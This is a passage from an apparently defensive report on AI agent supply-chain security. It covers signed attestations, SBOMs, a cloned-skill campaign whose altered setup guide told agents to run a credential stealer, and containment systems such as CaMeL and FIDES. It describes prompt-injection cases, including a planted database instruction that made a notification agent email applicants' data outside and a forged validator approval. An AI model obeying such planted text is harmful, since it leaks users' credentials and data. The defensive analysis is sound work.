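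Bloom reported the flaw in June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that a new trusted-publishing arrangement now expires unless it produces a successful release within 48 hours. That first release ties the arrangement to the repository's permanent identity. The article also says that only arrangements that had never produced a release were open to attack. Zorz doesn't mention this limit, and notes that GitHub's statement doesn't make clear whether arrangements in use before the fix got the same protection.

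Adding permanent numbers to identities can introduce new errors. BoostSecurity describes an early GitHub format that joined an organisation's name to its number with a hyphen. Names can also contain hyphens, so a stranger could have registered a name identical to another organisation's future identity. GitHub withdrew the format within about an hour of hearing about the problem, and later brought it back with an @ sign instead of the hyphen.

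A missing attestation can also be a warning. The blog AutoDoc Security Notes points out that genuine releases of Axios, a popular library for web requests, come from an attested build, while the malicious ones had no attestation because the attacker published them by hand with a stolen credential.

| Case | What the signature or attestation showed | What could have exposed the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
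| SolarWinds | The right company | A rebuild on a clean machine |
| Axios | Nothing, because there was none | A rule that every release needs an attestation |
| Red Hat | The right repository, but a temporary branch | A rule about which branches may publish |
| Bloom's test | A repository that had taken over an old name | A check of the permanent number |
| TanStack | The right repository, workflow and branch | A rebuild, or an alert for releases from failed runs |

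In the Axios, Red Hat and Bloom cases, a stricter installer could have caught the problem with information that already existed. TanStack is the harder case, because an installer could have checked every field against the correct expected value and still accepted the malware.

### Malicious authors and unchecked dependencies

An attacker can get a valid attestation without breaking into a build, by putting malware in a public repository and having GitHub's build service produce an accurate record of where it came from. SLSA states that it doesn't address producers who publish malicious software on purpose, or users who pick a package with a misleading name.

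An accurate record would still make some attacks harder to hide. The harmful code in flatmap-stream was in the npm package but not in the public source, and SLSA argues that an attested build would have revealed the difference. It should also have revealed the extra lines in xz's release archives. In both cases, though, the attacker controlled the project and could have put the code in the public source, where other people might have noticed it.

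A package's attestation doesn't cover its dependencies either. Its SLSA level is independent of theirs, so an L3 package may bring in dozens of others that have no attestation. An installer can check each of them in turn, but the expectation in *Verifying artifacts* is that it will almost always need exceptions. The example given is the compiler that built the compiler that built the compiler, which is Thompson's problem again and which signatures don't solve.

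Few organisations have time to check a whole dependency tree. SLSA addresses this with a verification summary, in which a trusted party checks many attestations and signs one overall result. This saves a lot of work, but users then rely on the verifier's judgement about packages they haven't examined.

### Signatures for skills, tools and media

Agents install too much software for people to realistically check every publisher. In *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, Adebayo (2026) reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work machine and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Checking 350 publishers at two minutes each would take almost 12 hours. Bloom sells protection against this risk, so its estimate may be high, but even a quarter as many would be too many to check by hand.

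An author can sign a skill by signing the hash of its whole folder. The signature would remain valid on exact copies and fail on altered ones, which would help with the many copies in circulation. However, the skill format doesn't require signatures, and there seems to be no published count of signed skills. Skills distributed through npm can use npm's attestations.

Who signs a skill matters as much as whether it is signed. A collection that signed every skill it accepted would also have signed AIR's fake skill. A signature from the author would at least have kept the author's identity separate from the collection's reputation.

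Provenance checks are more established for tool servers. The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, requires publishers to prove they control a domain before using a name based on it, or to log in to a GitHub account before using a name based on that account. This should prevent the scope squatting Underhill described on ClawHub, since a stranger can't claim a name under google.com. But a stranger can still buy a similar domain and get a verified name for it. The registry also lists servers without hosting their code, so a verified name shows who controls the listing, not what the server does.

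For photos, video and audio, the closest equivalent is Content Credentials, a standard backed by Adobe, Microsoft, Google and others. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file. Google's Pixel 10 phones add one to every photo, and several camera makers support the standard. Many websites remove the record when someone uploads a picture, so its absence proves little. A valid record can also mislead if, as with TanStack, the signing system works but its input is wrong. In 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could put a genuine signature on an image it hadn't authenticated.

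*Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* goes further. In this paper, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that cryptographic provenance, instead of a model's reading of a tool's description, should decide whether a tool may run. They list four conditions for using a tool safely:

- The tool's name leads to the intended tool.
- The tool suits what the user asked for.
- It has no more authority than the job needs.
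- The code that runs is the code that someone authenticated.

Signatures help a lot with the first and last of these conditions, but they can't show that a tool suits the request, and they don't limit its authority. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, a program for deleting files is the wrong tool even if it is properly signed. Signatures also don't help when an attacker has registered a package name that a model invented, because the agent would be requesting a name that the attacker owns.

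### An impostor's page with a valid signature

If every web page had a signature from its domain's owner, AIR could still have run its experiment with validly signed pages. It owned the lookalike domain that its skill linked to, so it could have signed both the original page and the replacement.

Secure web connections work much like this. Browsers traditionally displayed a padlock to show that a site controlled its domain and that the connection was encrypted, but fraudulent sites had padlocks too. An agent that accepted any page with a valid signature would have accepted AIR's.

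A rule that Stitch documentation must come from Google would have exposed the mismatch when someone reviewed the skill, while the page was still harmless. The difficulty is deciding who writes the rule. *Verifying artifacts* describes several ways to set such expectations for packages, and they give different results in this case.

With trust on first use, a program records the first publisher it sees and warns the user if the publisher later changes. This would have detected AIR's switch if the link had at first redirected agents to Google's own site, because the program would have recorded Google as the publisher. If AIR had instead served a copy of Google's text from its own domain, the program would have recorded AIR as the publisher and never given a warning.

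Another method lets the producer state what to expect, but a skill's producer is its author, who in this case was the attacker. The Go programming language avoids a separate list by using a package's repository address as its name, so the name and source always match. A web link also includes its source, because the domain is part of the address, but this didn't help because agents and scanners assumed a domain containing "Stitch" was Google's.

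The expectation therefore has to come from someone other than the skill's author. A company's security team or a marketplace could list the publisher's domains for each product, and a program outside the agent could block documentation for that product from any other domain. This is practical for a few dozen approved tools, but much less so for an agent searching the open web for the cause of an error message, because the best answer may be on a little-known author's blog.

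Even a correct list of domains can be too broad. Anyone with a Google account can publish a page on sites.google.com, and a browser that opens it will receive a valid certificate for a Google domain.

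## Bills of materials and recalling what was already used

An organisation that pins its dependencies and checks signatures will still sometimes use something harmful. When it finds out, it needs to know which of its systems are affected. In December 2021, many organisations couldn't tell which of their systems used Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. A flaw in it called Log4Shell let attackers run code on a server by getting a program to log a certain kind of text.

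Log4j's developers released a fix quickly, but many of the organisations at risk had Log4j only because it came inside products they bought or because another library needed it. Java developers often pack a program's libraries into one archive file, sometimes inside another archive, so a simple search for Log4j's file name missed many copies. Administrators had to ask their suppliers whether their products contained it, and those suppliers often had to ask their own.

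A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. With an accurate list for every product, those administrators could have searched for Log4j and had an answer in minutes.

### What the lists contain and who requires them

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies from 13 other countries, sets out what an SBOM should contain. It should list each component's name, version, producer, licence and hash, plus at least one identifier that other databases use. It should also show which components depend on which others, and who made the SBOM, when, and with what tool. If something is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether it is unknown or withheld.

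The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will soon require a bill of materials for hardware and software products sold in the EU.

| | US minimum elements | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Guidance that creates no new requirements | Binding law |
| Date | Published 29 July 2026 | Most duties apply from 11 December 2027 |
| Components to list | All, including transitive dependencies | At least the top-level dependencies |
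| Who can see the list | Anyone who needs it, subject to access controls | Authorities on request, and users if the manufacturer chooses |

For the project GitHub described, with 21 direct dependencies and 1,000 in total, a manufacturer could meet the EU minimum by listing only 21. Such a list might well have left out Log4j. CISA's guidance is meant to produce lists complete enough for buyers to conclude that a new flaw in an unlisted component doesn't affect them.

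US buyers can still require a software bill of materials by contract. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) advises companies seeking work on the Golden Dome missile defence programme that they will need detailed ones.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU law has required manufacturers to report severe incidents and any flaws that attackers are exploiting, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms. The first report is due within 24 hours, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). But manufacturers don't have to keep the list that would help find such flaws until December 2027. For products already on the market by then, they will have to keep one only if they substantially modify the product.

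### How complete the lists are

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed 334 organisations for its *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026). Of these, 62% found it quite or extremely difficult to make a highly complete list. While 51% needed lists that covered the full depth of dependencies, only 26% received them. When they bought ready-made commercial software, 39% never received a list, another 39% rarely did, and 2% always did. About two thirds of the sample were large companies, which tend to prepare early for new laws, so the results across all companies may be worse.

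Two lists for the same product can also differ even when both tools work correctly. Suppose a project accepts any 2.x version of a text parser. A tool that reads the project's description file before the build finds only that range. One that reads the lockfile finds version 2.3.1 and all of the parser's dependencies. A third tool that examines the finished program may find a library that a programmer copied in by hand but miss one that the build merged into other code. CISA now asks authors to record the stage at which they made the list, which at least helps explain such differences.

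Matching a bill of materials to warnings about flaws was also a serious barrier for 58% of ENISA's respondents. If the bill and the warning use different names for the same library, a search can miss the match.

Even a complete list of components doesn't show which ones are harmful. It would have shown event-stream's new dependency on flatmap-stream, but not that flatmap-stream was malicious. Only 7% of the organisations ENISA surveyed were fully using the lists they produced.

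### Lists for AI systems

The most common formats for bills of materials are CycloneDX, used by 44% of ENISA's respondents, and SPDX, used by 29%. Both are open and can now describe AI models and datasets as well as packages.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance in May on what a list for an AI system should contain. It has 50 elements in seven groups, most of them about models, training data and the list itself. It covers the parts of an agent unevenly:

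| What an agent depends on | Place in the G7 guidance |
| --- | --- |
| The model | 13 elements, including a hash |
| Training data | 10 elements, including a hash |
| Software packages | Part of an element for infrastructure software |
| Tools | An example under the same element |
| Skills | No element of their own |
| System prompt | No element of its own |
| Pages read during a task | None, though one example mentions data flows to outside services for web searches |

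A developer could list skills under a general element for a system's components, but nothing prompts them to. The working group also considered an element for a system's level of autonomy, which would help people judge how much damage a compromise could do. The group left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways.

The general US guidance has a similar gap. It lets authors leave out files that aren't code, and a SKILL.md file is prose. They may include security-relevant files such as configuration files, and SKILL.md arguably belongs with those because it can contain instructions for an agent to run commands.

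A more useful inventory for an agent would include the model's version; hashes of the system prompt, each skill's folder and each tool's description; and the full list of packages the skills install. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) argues that bills of materials for AI systems will become common only if customers ask for them, through contracts and regulation, and suppliers agree on the minimum contents.

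### What an agent's own record would need

Even a perfect inventory is incomplete once the agent opens its first web page, because agents choose many of their sources during a task. CISA notes a milder version of this problem for cloud software, which changes so often that a new list for every change might overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. An agent's sources can change with every task, so the list has to come from a record of what the agent did. For each source, the record would need:

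- **The address.** This shows where the text came from, but not which version the agent received.
- **A hash of the text.** This identifies the version, even if the page has changed since.
- **The time.** Investigators can compare it with the period when a site was under an attacker's control.
- **The source that pointed to it.** This shows how the agent got there.
- **The actions that followed.** These are what someone may have to undo.

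Suppose that an agent sets up a project for a company and leaves this record (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| Entry | Time | What the agent read | Hash | What pointed to it | What the agent did next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10:02 | The project's README | 3fa9 | The user | Created a folder |
| 2 | 10:04 | An installation guide on another site | 77c0 | Entry 1 | Installed package A |
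| 3 | 10:07 | A page about settings | e215 | Entry 2 | Changed a settings file and saved a note to memory |

A week later, the guide's owner announces that an intruder controlled the guide that morning. The company wants to know what the page affected.

1. It searches all its agents' records for the hash of the altered guide, 77c0, and finds entry 2. If nobody had saved the altered version, it could search for the guide's address during the hours of the intrusion.
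2. It collects everything the agent did after reading the guide: installing package A, changing the settings file and saving the note.
3. It follows the links forward. The agent reached the settings page only through the guide, so somebody should check that page too.
4. It searches for later tasks that used the note. One did, two days afterwards, and that agent emailed setup instructions to a colleague.

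The company now has four actions and one more page to check. It can leave the folder alone, because the agent created it before opening the guide. The record also shows that the README linked to the guide, so the company can warn the project's author.

### Where such records fall short

The search found everything the guide could have affected, which may be much more than it did affect. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on recording what agents do, distinguishes what influenced an action from what supported it. A false note in memory can cause an action without being evidence that the action was right. The survey's framework also marks some connections only as candidates, meaning that a source's content may have contributed to a claim but nobody has established that it supports the claim.

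In a long task, a harmful page read early could have influenced nearly all of the agent's actions. If an agent reads 60 pages and takes one action after each, and the third page turns out to be harmful, it could have influenced 58 of the 60 actions. Investigators could narrow these down by repeating the task with and without the page and comparing the results. They would need many repetitions, since the same agent can act differently each time.

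A record of what the agent read can also miss files. If a skill's script downloads a file, the file may never enter the agent's context window, so a separate program would have to log the machine's network connections to capture the download. The source that led the agent to an item can also be uncertain. The connection is clear when an agent follows a link, but when it reads a product's name in a README and then searches the web for it, a program has to infer the connection. Wang and colleagues suggest marking how each recorded relation came about, which would let an investigator give less weight to inferred ones.

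Records are also useful only if an attacker can't change them. An agent that can run commands might delete entries from its own log, so a program outside the agent should write the log. Among the 71 works that Wang and colleagues reviewed, few reported records designed to reveal tampering, and none of the benchmarks they catalogued tested the whole chain from source to action. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some.

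The entries themselves need a manageable amount of storage. If 1,000 agents each read 200 pages a day and each entry takes 500 bytes, a year of entries takes about 37 gigabytes. However, nobody can reconstruct a page from its hash. Storing the text too, at 50 kilobytes a page, would take about 3.7 terabytes a year, or less if the company stored identical pages only once.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the full record of an agent's work may contain customers' files, private emails and web addresses with access keys in them. Replacing short texts with hashes doesn't fully hide them, because anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Wang and colleagues list auditing that respects privacy among the field's open problems. Deleting records after 30 days would reduce the exposure, but flatmap-stream's harmful code went unnoticed for more than six weeks. By then, a company with that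 policy would have lost its records from the first days of the attack.

### A family of cloned skills

In July 2026, an attacker spread harmful copies of the skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign, which closely resembled AIR's experiment but stole real credentials.

The attacker registered a lookalike domain on 2 July, set up a matching GitHub organisation and copied Paperclip's whole repository. By 5 July, the copied skills were on skills.sh, unchanged from the originals and gaining installs. On 11 July, the attacker put the same altered setup guide in seven places in the copied repository. The guide instructed agents to download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys.

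The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. An agent would open the guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some skills also referred agents to another skill that led to the guide, so a reviewer could read the first skill's main file and find nothing wrong.

The same attacker published two harmful packages on PyPI, and defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for 22 days after the change and were on the marketplace's trending list for part of that time. Zenity found them on 1 August while preparing a conference talk. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed the repositories and listings within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

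By then, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family, but this isn't the number of victims. The total can count the same user several times, and it adds up installs of different skills. Several of the skills had counts near 300,000, so about 300,000 installs of the whole set could account for most of the total. Attackers have also inflated such counts before, as in ClawHavoc. Some agents that had the skills may never have opened the guide, although the attacker later added other ways to start the malware.

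Zenity advised companies to check whether their agents had used the skills or packages, and to search network logs for connections to the attacker's servers. If the malware had run, they should treat the agent and its machine as compromised. If they found no sign that it had run, they should still investigate, and replace any credentials within reach unless they could rule that out. An inventory would show which machines had the skills, and a run-time record would help show which agents had opened the guide. Without either, a company would have to search much as administrators did for Log4j.

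### Why removing a listing isn't a recall

Installing a skill normally copies its folder to the user's machine. The agent reads that copy and doesn't need to contact the marketplace again, so removing the listing prevents new installs but doesn't affect existing ones. Zenity warned that users had to delete the malicious skills themselves and that copies might remain in other repositories and collections, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

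Harmful skills can also come back under new names. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that after ClawHub removed a malicious skill called clawhub on 3 February, a variant called clawdhub1 was still available, with nearly 100 installs. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) notes that some skills from a campaign exposed in February were still available when the report came out in May.

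Software has a partial solution. Both harmful PyPI packages got entries in the OSV database, which a program can automatically compare with a bill of materials. CISA also recommends matching bills of materials to security advisories. For the harmful skills, Zenity published names and hashes, but each company had to search for them itself.

A revocation channel would send such warnings to every machine that might have a copy. It would need several parts:

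1. **An identifier that survives copying.** Names and addresses change when someone copies a skill. A hash of the whole folder changes if the copier edits any file, so the channel should also list hashes of individual harmful files. In the Paperclip campaign, one hash would have matched all seven copies of the setup guide. An attacker could change a single character to avoid the match, so the channel should list the attacker's domains too.
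2. **A publisher that people trust to revoke.** Anyone who could add entries freely could disable a competitor's skill. Each entry should have a signature and a stated reason, and authors need a way to appeal.
3. **A check outside the agent.** A program should compare installed skills with the list every time an agent loads one, because a skill may have been harmless when the user installed it.
4. **A rule for when the list is unavailable.** Blocking every skill would stop work whenever the service failed, while allowing every skill would let an attacker avoid the check by cutting the connection. A company could rely on a recent saved copy for a day or two, then block only skills that can run commands or reach credentials.
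5. **Instructions for cleaning up.** Deleting a skill doesn't remove programs it installed or notes it left in an agent's memory.

Machines should download the whole list rather than look up skills one at a time, so that the publisher doesn't learn which skills each company uses.

Li and colleagues report that the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now looks after the skill format. The Agentic AI Foundation could define a standard identifier and a place for revocation notices, but each agent product would have to check the notices.

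Linked pages would need a different kind of notice, because most agents don't keep a copy that a program could block. The notice would give the page's address, the hash of the harmful version and the hours when it was online, and a company could search its agents' records for a match. If an agent had already sent a password to an attacker, the company would have to replace the password, even if the notice arrived within minutes.

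## Limiting what retrieved content can make an agent do

Pins, signatures and recalls all depend on somebody knowing which content to trust. Containment limits what an agent can do after reading something harmful, on the assumption that this will sometimes happen. It can stop the agent from sending a password, which is better than replacing the password afterwards. Its central rule, the opposite of inherited trust, is that a result is no more trusted than the least trusted source behind it.

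### The least-trusted-source rule

In 1977, Kenneth Biba of the research organisation MITRE described a way to protect important files from improper changes. His model gives every program and every file an integrity level, which ranks how far people can rely on it. One version, the low-water mark policy, has three conditions, which *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks* (2016) applies to an operating system. Here i is the integrity level, s is a program and o is a file:

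1. A program may read any file, but afterwards i(s) = min(i(s), i(o)).
2. A program may write to any file, but afterwards i(o) = min(i(s), i(o)).
3. A program may start another only if the other's level is no higher than its own.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies the first condition to agents together with another of Biba's rules, which forbids a program to write to anything above its own level. The first condition records that the agent has read something unreliable, and the other rule then stops it from taking an important action.

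Suppose a user's requests have level 3, company files have level 2 and web pages have level 1. Emailing a customer requires at least level 2. The user asks the agent to email a customer about the company's returns policy.

| What the agent reads | Level of the source | Agent's level afterwards | Can it send the email? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's request | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| The company's policy file | 2 | min(3, 2) = 2 | Yes |
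| A web page that the file links to | 1 | min(2, 1) = 1 | No |

If trust passed along links, the page would count as part of the company's file and the email would go out. Under Biba's rule, the link does not raise the page's level. The page stays at level 1 whether it is one link away or five, so the rule works without a limit on link depth.

The same rule applies to the agent's own notes. A summary written at level 1 is also level 1, and any agent that later reads it drops to level 1. *ClawMMU* (2026) proposes this for agents' memory, where a new note would get the lowest authority of anything used to write it. A stranger's claim could then pass through several summaries without the system mistaking it for its own approval.

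But the rule is crude, because it blocks the email even if the page was harmless and had no effect on the message. The agent could have sent the email before opening the page, but it often needs the page to know what to write. An agent that browses the web for most of its tasks would spend most of its time at level 1, unable to do much.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

One way to avoid this drawback is to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. One plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools.

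Debenedetti and colleagues turned this idea into a working system called CaMeL in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. For the email about returns, it would go roughly like this:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no retrieved content. It writes a short program that opens the policy file, opens the page it links to, summarises both and emails the summary to the customer.
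2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the text of the file and the page in variables that the planning model can't see.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, which goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter tracks which sources each value came from. Before each use of a tool, it checks a policy, such as a ban on sending private data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

An instruction on the page to email the customer list to a stranger can't add that step to the program, because the program was complete before anything opened the page. The page can still affect the wording of the summary, and which branch the program takes if it includes a choice.

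Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Its designers also found two side channels that let an attacker infer private data from how the program runs, such as whether it stops with an error.

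CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent, summarised it, and put the summary into its instructions to a notification agent. The summary included an instruction planted in the database. The notification agent treated everything from the coordinator as if a user had written it, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers prove that any such hierarchy of agents has this gap if one of its tools returns untrusted data and the agents can pass results on freely.

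The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter keeps retrieved data out of the instructions. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. However, none of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the test can't show how much CaMeL would protect a leading model against a stronger attacker.

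The effect on usefulness was easier to measure. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. Stronger models seem to cope better with planning without seeing the retrieved content, but they still complete noticeably fewer tasks.

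### FIDES: labels on every piece of data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system designed at Microsoft. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything made from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both.

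A program outside the model checks these labels before the agent acts. An important action, such as a payment, must come from an agent that has read only trusted data. A message may go only to people who are allowed to read everything in it.

FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable only if reading it would tighten the limits on what the agent may do. The agent can still read the result and accept those limits, or it can put a question to a quarantined model that is allowed to give only certain answers. Suppose a user asks the agent to check some emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no, so it cannot pass on a planted instruction. If the answer is yes, a further query copies the date and participants into a fixed form, and the agent creates the event. A stranger could still get a false meeting added to the calendar,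 but could do little else.

The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks agents using GPT-4o completed without attacks. "Labels only" is close to the crude rule, in which the agent loses permissions as it reads everything.

| Setting | No defence | Labels only | FIDES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
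| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged equally over the four settings, agents completed 84% of tasks with no defence, 42% with labels alone and 50% with FIDES. Hiding untrusted text therefore recovered about a fifth of the completions lost with labels alone. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, the advantage of FIDES over labels alone doubled to about 16 percentage points.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the undefended agent and none on FIDES. Without its checks, FIDES allowed 21, so hiding the text stopped most of the attacks and the checks stopped the rest. The zero count excludes a few cases that the benchmark scored as successes, including some where the planted text changed only the wording of an answer.

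The labels in this test were also better than a company could expect. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real developer doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. Narisetty and colleagues consider this a weakness of the whole approach. If a user pastes in a stranger's text, the system treats it as the user's own words. They note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted.

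### When an attacker controls the reviewer

Some systems have one agent review what another proposes. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (September 2026), Safin, Zisad and colleagues tested whether a system can stay safe when that review fails. In their pipeline, a supervisor passed each task to a researcher, which read documents, then to a validator, which approved or refused the task, and finally to an executor, which could change a database of emails. They wrote 36 safe tasks and 24 unsafe ones.

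For one attack, they replaced the validator with a routine that always forged an approval. They ran each unsafe task three times, and all 72 attempts reached execution. They then made the executor itself check a signed token tied to the task and a separate policy listing which actions may touch which data. None of the 72 attempts reached execution with these checks, although the attacker still controlled the validator.

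The policy alone stopped every attack in this test. The token alone stopped none, because the attacker had the signing key and could produce valid tokens. The TanStack attackers got malware past signature checks in much the same way.

In the main test, the policy contained the correct answer for every task. The fall from 100% to 0% therefore shows that the executor enforced its policy, but it doesn't show that a company could write one that good. A simpler policy, handwritten without those answers, also gave the correct result on all 60 tasks, but the same team wrote both the policy and the tasks.

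In another test, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a fake approval. The validator treated this as suspicious and approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it also refused 49% of the safe ones. A filter that removed claims of earlier approval cut refusals of safe tasks to 7%, but the validator then approved about 3 of the 72 unsafe attempts, which the policy blocked. The fake approvals were easy to spot, and the study used one model and only 13 kinds of action, so the filter might do much worse against a subtler attacker. Subtler attacks wouldn't affect the policy, because it never reads the documents.

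### Simpler measures

Most organisations won't rebuild their agents around CaMeL or FIDES. They can still limit the damage with measures that software developers already use.

| Measure | Software counterpart | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated execution | Building each package in a disposable environment | Harm to anything inside the environment |
| Limits on outgoing connections | A firewall on a build machine | Leaks through a permitted service |
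| Permissions for each skill | Phone apps that need permission to use the camera | Misuse of a permission the skill needs |
| Confirmation before risky actions | npm 12's approval of install scripts | Approval by someone who didn't look |

**Isolated execution** doesn't depend on the agent noticing anything, which is why OpenDevin leaked no file in the tests by Kao and colleagues. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) packaged isolation with tool restrictions and a skill scanner in a coding agent that developers can install with one command. The operating system enforces the isolation, the agent can't lift it during a session, and every program the agent starts inherits it. The agent passed 23 basic tests, matching the best-secured commercial agent, but the tests checked only whether each control worked at all, not whether it would withstand a determined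 attacker. Gore also tried filtering malicious content but dropped the filters, partly because they added too much overhead.

**Limits on outgoing connections** would have blocked AIR's lookalike domain at any company that allowed connections only to listed sites, unless somebody had added the domain to the list when adding the skill. They help less when the attacker can use a permitted site. For example, an agent allowed to upload to GitHub can upload to a stranger's repository. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent that reads a password, puts it in an archive and uploads the archive to a permitted host. Each step passes when checked on its own. In the paper's system, once the agent has opened a sensitive file, the operating system marks the agent and every command it runs, and can apply stricter rules to anything they send.

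**Permissions for each skill** require somebody to decide what the skill needs, because the skill format doesn't require authors to declare it. In a system called Progent, a language model writes rules for each task, and an ordinary program checks every tool call against them. Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent with a small open model on part of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack meant to trick the rule-writing model succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though disguising the instruction may simply have made the agent less likely to follow it. Under attack, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent made about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

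This is one of the few tests in which the attacker adapted to a containment system. Defences that rely on a model to recognise bad text also looked strong until attackers adapted. Narisetty and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks broke twelve such defences, most with success rates above 90%. A fixed rule is probably harder to beat because persuasive text has no effect on it, but a small study with one hand-made attack can't establish that.

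**Confirmation before risky actions** is easy to add but uses up people's attention. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted the approvals agents needed on the AgentDojo tasks they completed. An agent using OpenAI's o3-mini needed about 48 when it asked before every important action. It needed 32 with labels and 19 with FIDES, because it had to ask only when an action would break the policy.

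They also built an agent called Prudentia, which knows the policy and takes it into account when planning. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 37 approvals and completed 75.7%. One of Prudentia's methods is to ask the user to approve a source instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions, but a harmful job would go through with the rest unless the user read the whole list.

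Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would always approve the right actions and stop the wrong ones. But they also warn that frequent requests lead people to approve without thinking, which would make the protection weaker than assumed. Asking half as often might improve people's decisions as well as save time, but the experiment had no human participants, so it couldn't measure this.

A system could also vary its response with the risk. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the trust in an agent's information and plan by the risk of the action. The agent acts if the result is high and asks first if it is middling, and the system refuses if it is low. An agent that had just read a stranger's page might still be able to create a folder without asking, but would have to ask before installing a package. Putting numbers on trust is difficult, though, and Biba's rule needs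 only a ranking.

### Tasks that depend on a stranger's instructions

The main objection to these limits is that people often want an agent to do what a linked page says. A developer who asks an agent to set up a project wants it to follow the installation guide. Under the least-trusted-source rule, opening the guide removes the agent's permission to install anything. CaMeL has a similar problem, because it has to complete its plan before reading the guide.

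In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan, which favours systems that plan in advance. All 60 AgentDyn tasks do, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. DRIFT is a system that plans in advance but lets a second check approve changes to the plan.

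| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |

The researchers chose only tasks of the kind CaMeL handles worst, so its zeros don't mean it would fail at most ordinary work. They also told every agent not to ask the user for confirmation, although asking is the usual way to proceed when a policy blocks something. Still, setting up software from a guide is the kind of task CaMeL handles worst. Many of the banking tasks in FIDES's own evaluation show the same problem. They ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the payment as designed. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field.

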